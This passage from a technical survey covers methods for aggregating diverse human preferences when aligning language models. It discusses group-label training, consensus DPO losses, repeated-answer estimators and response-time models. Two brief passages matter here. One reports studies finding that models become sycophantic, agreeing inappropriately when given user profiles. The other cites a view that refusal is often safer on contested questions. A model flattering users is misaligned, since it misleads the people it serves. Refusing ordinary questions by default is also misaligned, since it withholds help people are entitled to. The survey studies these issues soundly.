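The proof uses the same linear bounds on the logistic function but measures how far each response falls below the user's favourite, instead of how far it lies above zero. Comparisons can distort this shortfall by a factor of $K(\eta)$, which has no effect if the shortfall is zero. So if a group's members share a favourite that the KL limit allows the policy to return every time, the group's distortion approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

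A group gets a good guarantee even if its members only nearly agree. Suppose a group's average utility would be 0.92 if each member got their own favourite, and 0.90 under the best fixed policy. At $\eta=4.6$, with unlimited data, the trained policy gives the group at least 0.873, a distortion of at most 1.03. If those averages are instead 0.90 and 0.50, the sharper bound is useless and the group has only the general guarantee of 0.21. The sharper bound is better when $\rho_g$ is less than $\bar u_g^*/K(\eta)$, which is 43% of $\bar u_g^*$ at $\eta=4.6$.

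The developer loses little by using comparisons when the groups predict what people want, because how strongly people feel matters much less when a group's members want the same thing.

### The coffee and sky experiments

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on a public tasting survey in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They rescaled the ratings to utilities between 0 and 1, set aside 375 respondents to help choose the groups, and used the other 3,369 for the experiment. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, people with children, and people who work from home. Each training respondent supplied one simulated comparison, in which the higher-rated coffee always won and a coin flip settled ties. The reference policy served all four coffees equally often, and the KL limit was 0.5. They measured utility on respondents left out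 of training and averaged the results over many splits of the data.

In the second study, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The groups were based on the personas' education, technical background and preferred writing style. The table shows the distortion for the worst-off group in each run, averaged over runs.

| | GLHF | GLHF without groups | Nash learning | Untrained uniform policy |
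|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Sky answers | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.74 |

The coffee results show the hidden-minority problem in human ratings. Nash learning had a distortion of 1.005 for the whole population, so it lost almost nothing on average, but the worst-served group lost about a fifth of the achievable utility. A coffee chosen at random would have served that group better. Loosening the KL limit on training raised the worst group's distortion under Nash learning, since a less constrained single policy can move further toward the majority's taste. Under GLHF, the same change lowered the worst group's distortion.

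Most of GLHF's advantage over Nash learning in the coffee study comes from avoiding this harm. GLHF improves on the untrained policy by only 0.04. The uniform policy does much worse in the sky study, partly because two of the six answers are false, so it gives a false answer a third of the time.

The theorems don't explain these results. When comparisons always follow the ratings, $\eta$ is infinite, and so is the distortion bound. Simulated comparisons with $\eta=4$, where the limiting bound is 2.07, gave similar results (1.09 for GLHF against 1.27 for Nash learning on coffee). But with about 3,000 training respondents, the formula for $\varepsilon_g$ gives more than 2.5 for the smallest coffee group, and no margin can exceed 1. The KL limit also prevents the policy from serving any coffee more than 73% of the time, so it could not always serve a shared favourite.

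Both studies' designs favour a method that uses group labels. Brodkey and colleagues picked some groups because their tastes differed from the population's, and they had explored the coffee data beforehand. In the sky study, they shuffled the ratings within each persona and combined them into artificial respondents. This removes any lasting individual taste beyond the persona, so group membership predicts preferences unusually well. They didn't compare GLHF with other methods that use group labels, and each study covers only one question and a handful of fixed responses.

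### When one policy has to serve everyone

GLHF doesn't help when the developer doesn't know which groups a user belongs to at deployment, as with a chatbot that requires no account. Shirali and colleagues also see reasons to use a single policy for all users on questions of truth and safety.

Truth is a particular concern for GLHF because it treats whatever a group's members choose as good for them. If the members share a false belief and all like an answer that confirms it best, the sharper theorem implies that GLHF will learn to give that answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found such preferences in some datasets but not in others. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable response by 23 percentage points, while annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset collected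 in five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Giving a model more information about the user can also make it too agreeable, even without further training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar effect from stored user profiles, though not in every model. It also notes that a model can adapt to a user without simply agreeing. Neither study tested GLHF. A developer could still reasonably adapt the style of an answer to the user's groups while keeping its factual content the same for everyone.

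A developer with a single policy can still give minorities some weight by optimizing something other than the average. Two methods do this without group labels.

### Probability in proportion to support

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the policy to return each response with a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. Win rates don't determine this share, but they set an upper limit on it. People who rank a response first choose it in every comparison, so their share can't exceed its lowest win rate against any other response. The method makes each response's probability proportional to this limit.

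Suppose 40% of people rank three responses A > B > C, 35% rank them B > C > A, and 25% rank them C > B > A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who rank it first | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Lowest win rate | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Proportional method | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Nash learning without a KL limit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The lowest win rates add up to 1.25, so the method guarantees each response at least $1/1.25$, or 80%, of its true share. The developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons. It can be much lower when there are many responses, and Kim and colleagues prove that with $m$ responses, no method using only win rates can always guarantee more than $2/m$ of every share. They also limit the gain from misreporting preferences, so that a group with share $w$ can't raise the probability of its favourite response above $(1+w)/2$.

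The drawback of the proportional policy is that most people like it less in direct comparisons. In an experiment with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, it won 60% of comparisons with a random film, against 77% for Nash learning. It gave every film a probability of at least 49% of that film's share of first choices, while Nash learning gave some films zero probability. The guarantee depends only on first choices, so it ignores the strength of preferences and how people rank the remaining responses.

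The guarantee also assumes that people always choose the response they prefer. If choices in the uniform population were noisy, the proportional method would return A 47.4% of the time, although nobody prefers it.

### A set of reward functions that disagree as people do

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with a small weighted set of reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that give $y_1$ the higher reward equals the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$. The method approximates this share, and its error is the average squared gap between the weight and the share. It doesn't require annotator identities, but it requires several people's votes on each comparison.

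A small set of reward functions can achieve a low error. If we draw $k$ annotators at random and weight their reward functions equally, the expected squared error on a pair with win rate $p$ is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. So some set of 25 functions has an error of 0.01 or less. We can't build the set this way in practice, because we don't observe the annotators' reward functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for one prompt with known win rates. In practice, they add reward models one at a time and train each on the remaining errors.

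On four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single reward that always sides with one response. That baseline is easy to beat. In one of the datasets, the average majority was 63%. If every pair split 63 to 37, always siding with the majority would give an error of 0.137, while predicting an even split would give 0.017. A single Bradley-Terry reward would be a more informative comparison because, like the sets, it predicts win rates between 0 and 1.

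A developer can use the set to show several answers, combine them into one, let users choose a perspective, or pick a reward function at random for each query. Calibration doesn't guarantee anything about average utility. Many different sets match the same win rates, so the functions may not correspond to real groups. Noise is a problem here too, since a calibrated set for the uniform population gives 47.4% of its weight to functions that prefer A. For highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the population's split.

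They also show how to remove reward functions that disagree with the population much more often than the one that disagrees least. This could exclude extreme views, but it can also exclude an ordinary minority. Suppose 90% of people agree on every pair and the other 10% always prefer the opposite. The minority's reward function disagrees with a random annotator 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority's. A cutoff at five times the lowest rate removes the minority's reward function but raises the calibration error only from 0 to 0.01.

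## An exact objective that needs a label from every type of annotator

The methods so far only approximate the target policy, because anonymous comparisons don't identify it. If a developer can get a member of every user type to label every comparison, the data do identify it. Shirali and colleagues show that a small change to DPO's loss then recovers the target policy exactly. However, the new loss learns only from comparisons on which all the types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent loss of the same form can learn from the rest.

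### What agreement reveals

Suppose there are $k$ equally common types, and one member of each type chooses between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The annotators answer independently, so the probability that they all choose $y_1$ is the product of the $\sigma(\Delta_u)$, and the probability that they all choose $y_2$ is the product of the $\sigma(-\Delta_u)$. Since $\sigma(t)/\sigma(-t)=e^t$,

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all choose }y_1)}{\Pr(\text{all choose }y_2)}=\prod_u e^{\Delta_u}=e^{k\bar\Delta}.$$

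Among unanimous comparisons, $y_1$ therefore wins with probability $\sigma(k\bar\Delta)$. This depends on the average reward difference and on nothing else about the types.

The rest of the derivation follows DPO. We replace $\bar\Delta$ with $h$, the difference between the policy's induced rewards, and look for the policy that makes the unanimous choices most likely. The consensus loss for one comparison is

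$$\ell_{\mathrm{cons}}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma(k\,h) & \text{if all choose } y_1,\\ -\log\sigma(-k\,h) & \text{if all choose } y_2,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With one type of annotator, this objective is the ordinary DPO loss. With several types, its minimiser converges to the target policy as the dataset grows, provided annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose three types of annotator have reward differences of 2, −1 and −0.4, so that $y_1$ is better by 0.2 on average. The numerical examples in this section are calculations from the model. All three types choose $y_1$ with probability $0.881\times0.269\times0.401\approx0.095$ and $y_2$ with probability $0.119\times0.731\times0.599\approx0.052$. The ratio is 1.82, or $e^{0.6}$, and dividing 0.6 by three gives the true average of 0.2. With anonymous labels, $y_1$ would have a win rate of 0.517, and DPO would fit a difference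 of 0.068. At β = 0.1, with a reference policy that makes the responses equally likely, the target policy gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.88, while DPO gives it 0.66. But the three types agree only 15% of the time, so the consensus loss discards the other 85% of comparisons.

The loss also gives the right result for the summary example. Medium-length summaries narrowly beat short ones across all comparisons, but they win only 27% of the unanimous comparisons.

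Some pairs produce unanimous labels much more often than others, but this doesn't bias the result if the model can represent the target policy. That policy matches the unanimous win rate of every pair, so it minimises the loss however often each pair appears.

Developers sometimes remove contested comparisons to clean their data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the public release of HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings of model responses, leaves out samples with high disagreement. This filtering has the same effect as the consensus loss only if each label comes from a different type. If $k$ annotators are drawn at random from a population where one response has win rate $p$, they all choose that response with probability $p^k$ and the other with probability $(1-p)^k$. Among unanimous comparisons, the log odds are then $k$ times the difference that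 DPO would have fitted to the unfiltered data, so any error in its sign remains. In the 70/30 population, A is better on average, but B wins 53% of single comparisons and 58% of unanimous ones among three random annotators.

### Why every disagreement has to go

Disagreements do contain information. If type A often chooses $y_1$ while the other types choose $y_2$, that shows something about how strongly A prefers $y_1$. Theorem 6.2 in Shirali and colleagues' paper nevertheless rules out using this information in a direct loss. The theorem makes four assumptions:

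- The loss is an average of separate terms, one for each comparison.
- Each term depends on the labels and on the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy give to the responses, but not on the prompt or responses in any other way.
- Annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- There are more than three types, so at least four.

If such a loss is consistent, its terms for contested comparisons can't depend on the policy, so those comparisons have no effect on training.

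To see why, compare two populations with the same average difference.

| | All three types 0.2 | Type A 2, type B −1, type C −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All choose $y_1$ | 0.166 | 0.095 |
| All choose $y_2$ | 0.091 | 0.052 |
| Ratio of these two | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Only A chooses $y_1$ | 0.111 | 0.386 |
| Only A chooses $y_2$ | 0.136 | 0.013 |

The target policy is the same for both populations. Suppose the loss moved the policy slightly towards $y_1$ whenever only A chose it. That would happen 3.5 times as often in the second population, so other terms would have to cancel the extra movement exactly for every population with the same average.

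A short proof shows that they can't. Shirali and colleagues first show that each term can depend on the policy only through $h$. Changing the rewards of other responses changes the total probability that the target policy gives to $y_1$ and $y_2$, but not the reward difference that the loss has to recover. Let $g_S(h)$ be the derivative of the term for a comparison in which exactly the types in the set $S$ choose $y_1$. If the target policy minimises the expected loss, the expected derivative is zero at $h=\bar\Delta$. Dividing it by the probability that everyone chooses $y_2$ gives

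$$\sum_S g_S(\bar\Delta)\prod_{u\in S}w_u=0,\qquad w_u=e^{\Delta_u}.$$

This must hold for all positive $w_u$ whose product is $e^{k\bar\Delta}$. The product over $S$ is constant if $S$ is empty, where it equals 1, or contains everybody. For any other $S$, it changes as preferences shift between types, and no two of these sets give the same function. The contested terms therefore can't cancel each other, so $g_S$ must be zero for each of them. The two unanimous terms only have to cancel each other, which the consensus loss achieves.

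This argument also works for two or three types. The published proof needs four because it isolates a few patterns of labels at a time by letting some choice probabilities approach 0 or 1. The cancellation condition leaves some freedom in how the loss treats unanimous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues give a second consistent loss that has a different formula but discards the same comparisons.

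With one label per type, the exact objective also requires the types to make up equal shares of the population. Suppose type A makes up 70% and type B 30%. The target depends on $0.7\Delta_A+0.3\Delta_B$, while the odds of unanimity depend on $\Delta_A+\Delta_B$. The proof above then forces every derivative to be zero, including those for unanimous comparisons, so no consistent loss of this form exists. The developer could solve this by collecting labels in proportion to the shares, with seven from type A and three from type B for each comparison.

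### How many comparisons are left

Collecting ten labels per comparison would make unanimity very rare. In the 70/30 population, seven members of the majority and three of the minority would all agree in roughly one of every 10,000 comparisons. The developer would therefore need about 100,000 labels for each comparison that the loss can use.

Unanimity becomes rarer as the number of types grows, even when no type has a preference. If every type chooses by coin flip, they all agree on 25% of comparisons when there are three types but only 0.2% when there are ten.

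MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, gives some idea of how much data the consensus loss would discard with real annotators. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of responses. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that on 27.6% of the pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. On 23.6% of those pairs, the crowdworkers' label differed from the experts'. All four therefore agreed on only about 21% of the pairs, including any that they all called a tie. If each annotator represented a separate type, the consensus loss would discard at least 79% of the dataset.

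Most of these disagreements are probably not careless mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that factors such as length, technical complexity and ambiguous prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. This is a problem for the consensus loss because it gets the least data on the questions that divide users most, where DPO's errors tend to be largest.

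### A reward model for each type

Theorem 6.2 applies only to losses that train the policy directly on the annotators' labels. Shirali and colleagues suggest a less direct method that uses all the data:

1. Train a separate reward model on the labels from each type.
2. Average the models' rewards, weighting each type by its share of the population.
3. Use the average reward to relabel a set of comparisons.
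4. Run ordinary DPO on the new labels.

Everyone within a type has the same reward function, so ordinary reward modelling is consistent in step 1, and contested comparisons are as useful as any others. The theorem doesn't rule this method out, because the new label for a pair depends on reward models trained on the whole dataset.

Shirali and colleagues don't specify how to relabel the comparisons. The new label should favour $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. If it always favoured the response with the higher average reward, the labels would no longer show how much better that response was, and DPO would keep widening the gap between the two responses.

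The method needs extra training and memory for each type, but its data requirements are weaker than those of the consensus loss. Different types can label different comparisons, and if the types have unequal shares, only the weights in step 2 change. The method therefore looks like the better choice when the developer knows each annotator's type. Less information about annotators may also be enough to rank responses. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies one example, repeated comparisons by the same user.

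Both methods still require everyone within a type to have the same preferences. For a single pair, each method recovers the average of the log odds of the types' win rates, which equals the average reward difference only under that condition. If one type were the 70/30 population, both methods would use 0.10 as its average reward difference instead of the correct −0.20.

Calling annotators "experts" doesn't guarantee this agreement. The two experts in MultiPref disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Jha concludes that the dataset's assumption of no variability within a group is false. That may well be right, but we can't tell from the disagreement rate alone whether the experts had different preferences or were nearly indifferent.

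### Accuracy for a fixed number of labels

An exact method can be less accurate than a biased one when data are limited. We can compare the methods on the pair with differences of 2, −1 and −0.4, counting each individual answer as one label. If $m$ comparisons have a win rate of $p$, the fitted log odds have a variance of about $1/(m\,p(1-p))$.

Anonymous DPO can use all $n$ labels, so its variance is about $4.0/n$. It also has a bias of 0.132, which adds 0.0174 to its expected squared error however many labels the developer collects. The consensus loss has no such bias, but $n$ labels give only $n/3$ complete comparisons, of which 14.7% are unanimous. The log odds fitted to these have a variance of $89/n$. Dividing them by three to get the average difference reduces the variance by a factor of nine, to $9.9/n$. If we instead fit each type separately and average the results, the variance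 is $6.3/n$. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the fitted difference, whose true value is 0.2.

| Labels on this pair | Anonymous DPO | Consensus loss | Average of separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0.177 |
| 340 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.136 |
| 1,000 | 0.146 | 0.099 | 0.079 |
| 10,000 | 0.133 | 0.031 | 0.025 |

The consensus loss becomes more accurate than DPO only beyond about 340 labels, when the developer has about 17 unanimous comparisons. Averaging separate fits becomes more accurate than DPO at about 130 labels and is more accurate than the consensus loss throughout.

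The consensus loss is less wasteful than the 85% figure suggests. Its variance is only 1.6 times that of the method that uses every label, because a unanimous comparison provides direct evidence about the sum of the three differences, the quantity the developer needs. The advantage disappears as types are added. With $k$ indifferent types, the ratio of the two variances is $2^{k-1}/k$, which is 1.3 for three types and 51 for ten.

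The break-even point also depends heavily on how strongly people disagree. If every difference in the example were half as large, DPO's bias would fall from 0.132 to 0.022, and the consensus loss would need about 4,900 labels to outperform DPO. A developer whose annotators disagree mildly could reasonably keep using DPO, or add the first-order correction if each annotator gives two answers.

This calculation considers a single pair, whereas real datasets have very few labels per pair and the model has to generalise across pairs. This generalisation reduces the variance of every method, so the consensus loss could outperform DPO with far fewer labels on each pair. DPO's bias would also change, because its errors on different pairs might cancel or reinforce each other. The consensus loss might no longer be exact if the model can't represent the target policy, because minimising the loss would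 then mean trading off errors on different pairs, with more weight on pairs where people usually agree.

The variance formulas are also rough for small samples. With ten labels from the type that prefers $y_1$ by 2, there is a 28% chance that all ten favour $y_1$, in which case the separately fitted difference is infinite. In practice, regularisation would prevent this but add a little bias.

Finally, the comparison assumes that every label costs the same. Finding an annotator of each type for every pair of responses is likely to cost more than using whoever is available, and this difference favours DPO and, to a lesser extent, separate reward models.

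### Tests of the consensus loss

Shirali and colleagues first tested the consensus loss in the same artificial environment as the first-order correction. The loss largely recovered the target policy, but training data were plentiful there, so the test shows little about efficiency.

For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on prompts and response pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They replaced the human labels with choices by three simulated annotator types, whose rewards depended only on the combined length of the prompt and response. One type preferred long text, another short, and the third medium-length. The dataset had 160,800 pairs for training and 17,104 for testing.

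Shirali and colleagues compared training with the consensus loss to ordinary training on anonymous data, where one randomly chosen type of annotator labelled each pair. They measured how often each model put the two responses in the same order as the true average reward, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

| | Ordinary training | Consensus loss | Range of gains across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
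| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% | 1.9 to 6.6 points |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% | 1.0 to 8.7 points |

The consensus loss did better with every seed, for both reward models and DPO. Shirali and colleagues say the average gain of 4.3 points amounts to 368 additional test cases, but 4.3% of 17,104 pairs is about 735.

This experiment doesn't show the disadvantages of the consensus loss, because the three types of simulated annotator answered each training pair repeatedly until they all agreed, and the agreed answer became the label. Training with the consensus loss therefore used 160,800 unanimous comparisons, and the baseline used the same number of single labels. When the types that prefer long and short text have opposite preferences on a pair, they give the same answer at most half the time, so the pair needs at least two rounds of three labels on average. That is at least six labels, compared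 with one for the baseline.

Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra labels rather than from removing DPO's bias. A fairer test would give ordinary DPO as many labels as the repeated questioning used, and include separately trained reward models, which Shirali and colleagues recommend but did not test here. It could also measure the size of the fitted reward differences, because the consensus loss should recover both that and the order of the rewards, while the published accuracies depend only on the order.

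Real annotators may remember and repeat their first answers, so the developer would have to recruit new members of each type until one group happened to agree.

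## How much extra information per annotator buys how much accuracy

Developers can collect more than anonymous comparisons without getting a label from every type of annotator. They can ask for repeated answers to the same question, record how long each answer took, or offer three responses instead of two. For repeated answers, we can calculate how much error each extra answer removes.

### What each repeated answer adds

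Suppose a person picks B over A with probability $p$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person's reward difference is the log odds of $p$, which we can write as a series:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Aiyer and Shao use this series because a developer can estimate its terms from people's answers. If someone answers the same question $k$ times independently, they pick B every time with probability $p^k$ and A every time with probability $(1-p)^k$. With $d$ answers per person, the developer can estimate the first $d$ terms.

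The first term is $2p-1$, so with one answer per person the estimate is B's winning margin. Each further term moves each person's estimate closer to the true value, but the error in the population average can grow before it shrinks. The next table gives values of the series for the divided population, in which 70% prefer B by 1 and 30% prefer A by 3. It assumes an unlimited number of people and a reference policy that makes A and B equally likely.

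| Answers per person | Majority's preference for B (true value 1) | Minority's preference for A (true value 3) | Average difference (true value −0.20) | Probability of B at β = 0.1 (target 0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.91 | +0.052 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.36 | +0.078 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 1.65 | +0.078 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 2.23 | +0.008 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 2.32 | −0.010 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 2.78 | −0.134 | 0.21 |
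| 40 | 1.00 | 2.95 | −0.185 | 0.14 |

The series converges quickly for weak preferences and slowly for strong ones. After three answers, the estimate captures 82% of the majority's preference but only 55% of the minority's, so the average moves further in the wrong direction. The average first has the correct sign after eight answers, but the policy is still far from the target.

Asking every annotator exactly twice doesn't improve this estimator. Since $p^2-(1-p)^2=2p-1$, the second term is half the first for every annotator, so the second answer only multiplies the estimate by 1.5.

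To compute the estimate, the developer averages $H_W-H_{d-W}$ over people, where $W$ is the number of times a person picks B in $d$ answers and $H_k=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1k$, with $H_0=0$. The expected value of each person's contribution equals the sum of the first $d$ terms of the series. Someone who picks B in six of eight answers contributes 0.95, slightly less than the observed log odds of 1.10. Someone who picks B all eight times contributes 2.72, while the observed log odds are infinite.

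### How many repeats a ranking needs

Aiyer and Shao study leaderboards that rank language models by average utility across users and tasks. Each user compares the same two models on the same task $d$ times, and utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest gap in average utility between any two models. They prove that the $d$ needed to guarantee the correct ranking grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

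It is enough for the number of repeats to grow logarithmically as the gap shrinks, because the dropped terms shrink at least as fast as $\sigma(\eta)^d$, where $\eta$ is the choice sharpness. Each halving of the gap therefore adds roughly the same number of repeats. The number of sampled users must still grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, because detecting a smaller gap requires a more precise average.

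Fewer repeats can't be enough because $d$ answers per person don't determine the sign of the average reward difference. The probability of any pattern of $d$ answers is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $d$, so the data determine only the population averages of $p, p^2,\dots,p^d$. Since the log odds is not a polynomial, two populations can agree on all of these averages while their average reward differences have opposite signs. When $d=1$, this is the familiar case of two populations with the same win rate. Such pairs still exist for larger $d$, but the largest possible gap between their average reward differences shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows.

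A more obvious method fits each user's utility difference by maximum likelihood, keeps it between −1 and 1, and averages the results. This needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ repeats. If a user's true difference is 1, sampling error can lower the fitted value but cannot raise it, which creates a bias of about $1/\sqrt d$. In the example from Aiyer and Shao's proof, slightly more than a third of users have a difference of 1 and the rest have a difference of −½. The true average is just above zero, but the average fitted value is below zero, so adding users makes the wrong ranking more likely.

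The logarithmic result treats choice sharpness as fixed, so it doesn't show how strongly the number of repeats needed can depend on sharpness. The next table, calculated from the series, shows how many repeats are needed to make the series' bias smaller than the gap for every population, given unlimited users.

| Smallest gap in average utility | Repeats at η = 1 | Repeats at η = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
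| 0.01 | 10 | about 200 |
| 0.001 | 16 | about 380 |

Shrinking the gap tenfold less than doubles the number of repeats, but raising $\eta$ from 1 to 4.6 multiplies it by more than 20. Consistent annotators are harder to learn from in this setting because someone who picks B 99% of the time reveals the strength of that preference only through rare exceptions. A different estimator might need far fewer repeats, since the published lower bound implies only that a gap of 0.01 at $\eta=4.6$ requires at least 7. Aiyer and Shao also prove a logarithmic bound for a method that corrects the bounded fits with a lookup table, but their bound on the number of users is higher for that method.

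### Asking people a random number of times

A developer can keep the benefit of the later terms without asking every user so many questions. In Aiyer and Shao's randomised scheme, the developer draws a random number $K$ for each user and asks the question $K$ times. Most users answer once or twice, and a few answer many times. The developer divides the $k$th term by the probability of reaching $k$ answers, to compensate for the users who stopped earlier. The expected estimate is then the same as if everyone had answered the maximum number of times.

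With the settings used at $\eta=1$, the average number of answers never exceeds about 2.3, no matter how small the gap is. The same rule gives an average of about 5.3 at $\eta=4.6$. If the developer doesn't know the gap in advance, the scheme also works without a maximum number of questions, but then an unlucky user could face a very long series of them.

The randomised scheme uses fewer answers but needs more users, because a few long runs of answers get large weights and make the estimate noisier. In one simulation with at most 32 answers per user-task pair, the ordinary series method found the full ranking in 60% of trials with 100,000 pairs and 3.2 million answers. The randomised scheme succeeded in only 9% of trials with the same number of pairs, but in 64% with a million pairs and about 2.3 million answers. It therefore suits a platform with many users who each vote only a few times.

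### The Arena experiment

Aiyer and Shao based that simulation on votes from Chatbot Arena. They sorted prompts into 30 groups, fitted a Bradley-Terry score for each language model within each group, and selected five models. They then rescaled the scores so that neighbouring models in the ranking differed by 0.005 in average utility. The table shows the smallest number of repeats they tried at which each method would rank all five models correctly given unlimited data.

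| | Actual mix of prompts | Mix chosen to be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging bounded fits | 1 | 96 |
| Bounded fits corrected by a lookup table | 16 | 16 |
| Series method | 1 | 4 |
| Randomised scheme | 1 | at most 4, average 1.8 |

The difficult mix is designed to mislead a method that uses one answer. It changes each group's share by up to a factor of five but leaves every model's average utility the same. Even a blend made up of 80% difficult mix needed only one answer, so the large advantage over bounded fits depends on an artificial mix of prompts.

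This is encouraging for leaderboards, but the experiment leaves out much of the disagreement because it gives everyone who voted on prompts in the same group the same fitted score. The simulation also sets $\eta=1$, at which the logistic function is nearly linear over the range of utilities and one answer is already almost unbiased. In the synthetic tests with strong disagreement and a gap of 0.002, the bounded fits needed 24,576 repeats, compared with 12 for the series method.

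Existing data contain very few repeats. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three votes per user. The method also assumes that each person's answers are independent. If everyone in the divided population repeated their first answer, eight answers per person would give an estimate of +0.14 instead of −0.010. A platform could reduce this problem by using new prompts of the same kind. But each person's win probability would then vary between prompts, and the method would average those probabilities before taking log odds, which would reintroduce the original error within each person.

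### What response times reveal

A single answer can reveal much more if the developer also records how long it took. In the drift-diffusion model that Echenique and colleagues use, a person's evidence at time $t$ is

$$E_t=vt+B_t.$$

Here $v$ is the strength of the person's preference for B over A, and $B_t$ is random noise (Brownian motion). The person picks B if the evidence reaches a threshold $b$ first, and A if it reaches $-b$ first. The probability of picking B is $\sigma(2bv)$, so $2bv$ is the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model.

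Write $z_i=1$ if person $i$ picks B and $z_i=-1$ if they pick A, and let $t_i$ be the response time. The estimate of the average preference is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,w_b(t_i),\qquad w_b(t)=\frac{\sum_{k\ge0}\big(\frac{c_k^2}{t}-1\big)e^{-c_k^2/(2t)}}{\sum_{k\ge0}(-1)^k c_k\,e^{-c_k^2/(2t)}},\quad c_k=(2k+1)b.$$

If the developer knows $b$, the expected value of $\hat\mu$ is exactly the average of $v$. Multiplying it by $2b$ gives the average reward difference.

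The weight $w_b(t)$ is large for quick answers and close to zero for slow ones. If an indifferent person takes 10 seconds on average, a choice made in 2 seconds counts as 8.0 on the reward scale, one made in 4 seconds as 3.0, one made in 8 seconds as 0.65, and one made in 16 seconds as 0.03. Indifferent people sometimes answer quickly too, but they pick A and B equally often, so their votes cancel out on average.

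One timed answer can give an unbiased estimate of the log odds of an annotator's choice, which no fixed number of untimed answers can do. The average of any quantity computed from $d$ binary answers is a polynomial in the choice probability $p$, and no polynomial equals the log odds for every $p$. A response time can take infinitely many values, which leaves enough freedom to weight the answer by a function of its response time so that the average equals the log odds for every strength of preference.

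These weighted votes are noisy. In the divided population, it takes roughly 1,700 timed votes to place the estimate two standard errors below zero. With repeated questions, about 700 people would each have to answer 20 times, for a total of roughly 15,000 answers. If each person answered only eight times, the expected estimate would be so close to zero that more than 100,000 people would be needed. (All three figures are approximate calculations from the models.)

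### When thresholds and reading times differ

The developer doesn't know $b$ in practice, so Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest answers, whose speed depends mainly on the distance to the threshold and hardly at all on the person's preference. They average $e^{-\lambda t_i}$ over all responses for a large $\lambda$, which makes the slow answers almost irrelevant. Taking $-\log$ of the average and dividing by $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ gives an estimate that converges to $b$, and combining the results at $\lambda$ and $4\lambda$ removes most of the remaining bias. But $\lambda$ has to grow very slowly with the sample size, because few people answer fast enough to affect the average much when $\lambda$ is large. For a million votes, they use a $\lambda$ of only about 51.

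If annotators have different thresholds, the basic estimate converges to the lowest threshold in the population, so a few hasty annotators could distort the weights for everyone. If thresholds vary with something the developer records, such as the task or the interface, the developer can estimate a separate threshold for each group.

Reading time is a bigger obstacle for language models. If everyone takes the same time to read before deciding, the two-value estimate of $b$ fails, but a version with three values of $\lambda$ recovers both the reading time and the threshold. Echenique and colleagues don't address reading times that vary randomly between people, leaving them for future work. In the example above, misjudging the reading time by only 4 seconds could change a vote's weight from 3.0 to 0.65. For long responses, Echenique and colleagues suggest adding a feature for reading difficulty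 to the preference $v$. However, slow reading delays a choice without favouring either response, so it isn't clear that this would help.

When rewards are linear in features of the responses, the developer can regress $z_i w_b(t_i)$ on the feature differences by ordinary least squares. As the data grow, this recovers the direction and length of the average preference vector, so the developer can pick the response that is best on average. Echenique and colleagues point out that the distortion then falls to 1, which no method can guarantee from one untimed comparison per person.

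In synthetic tests with 1,000 to 10 million choices, the error of the Bradley-Terry fit levelled off, while the error of the response-time method kept falling. Another test used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and $10 later. The target was the average of preference vectors fitted separately to each person's choices. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the response-time estimate was about 3.6° from the target, and the Bradley-Terry estimate was about 6.5° from it. This supports the response-time method, but the Bradley-Terry estimate was already close, and people could read each question in a few seconds. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

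### Choosing among three responses

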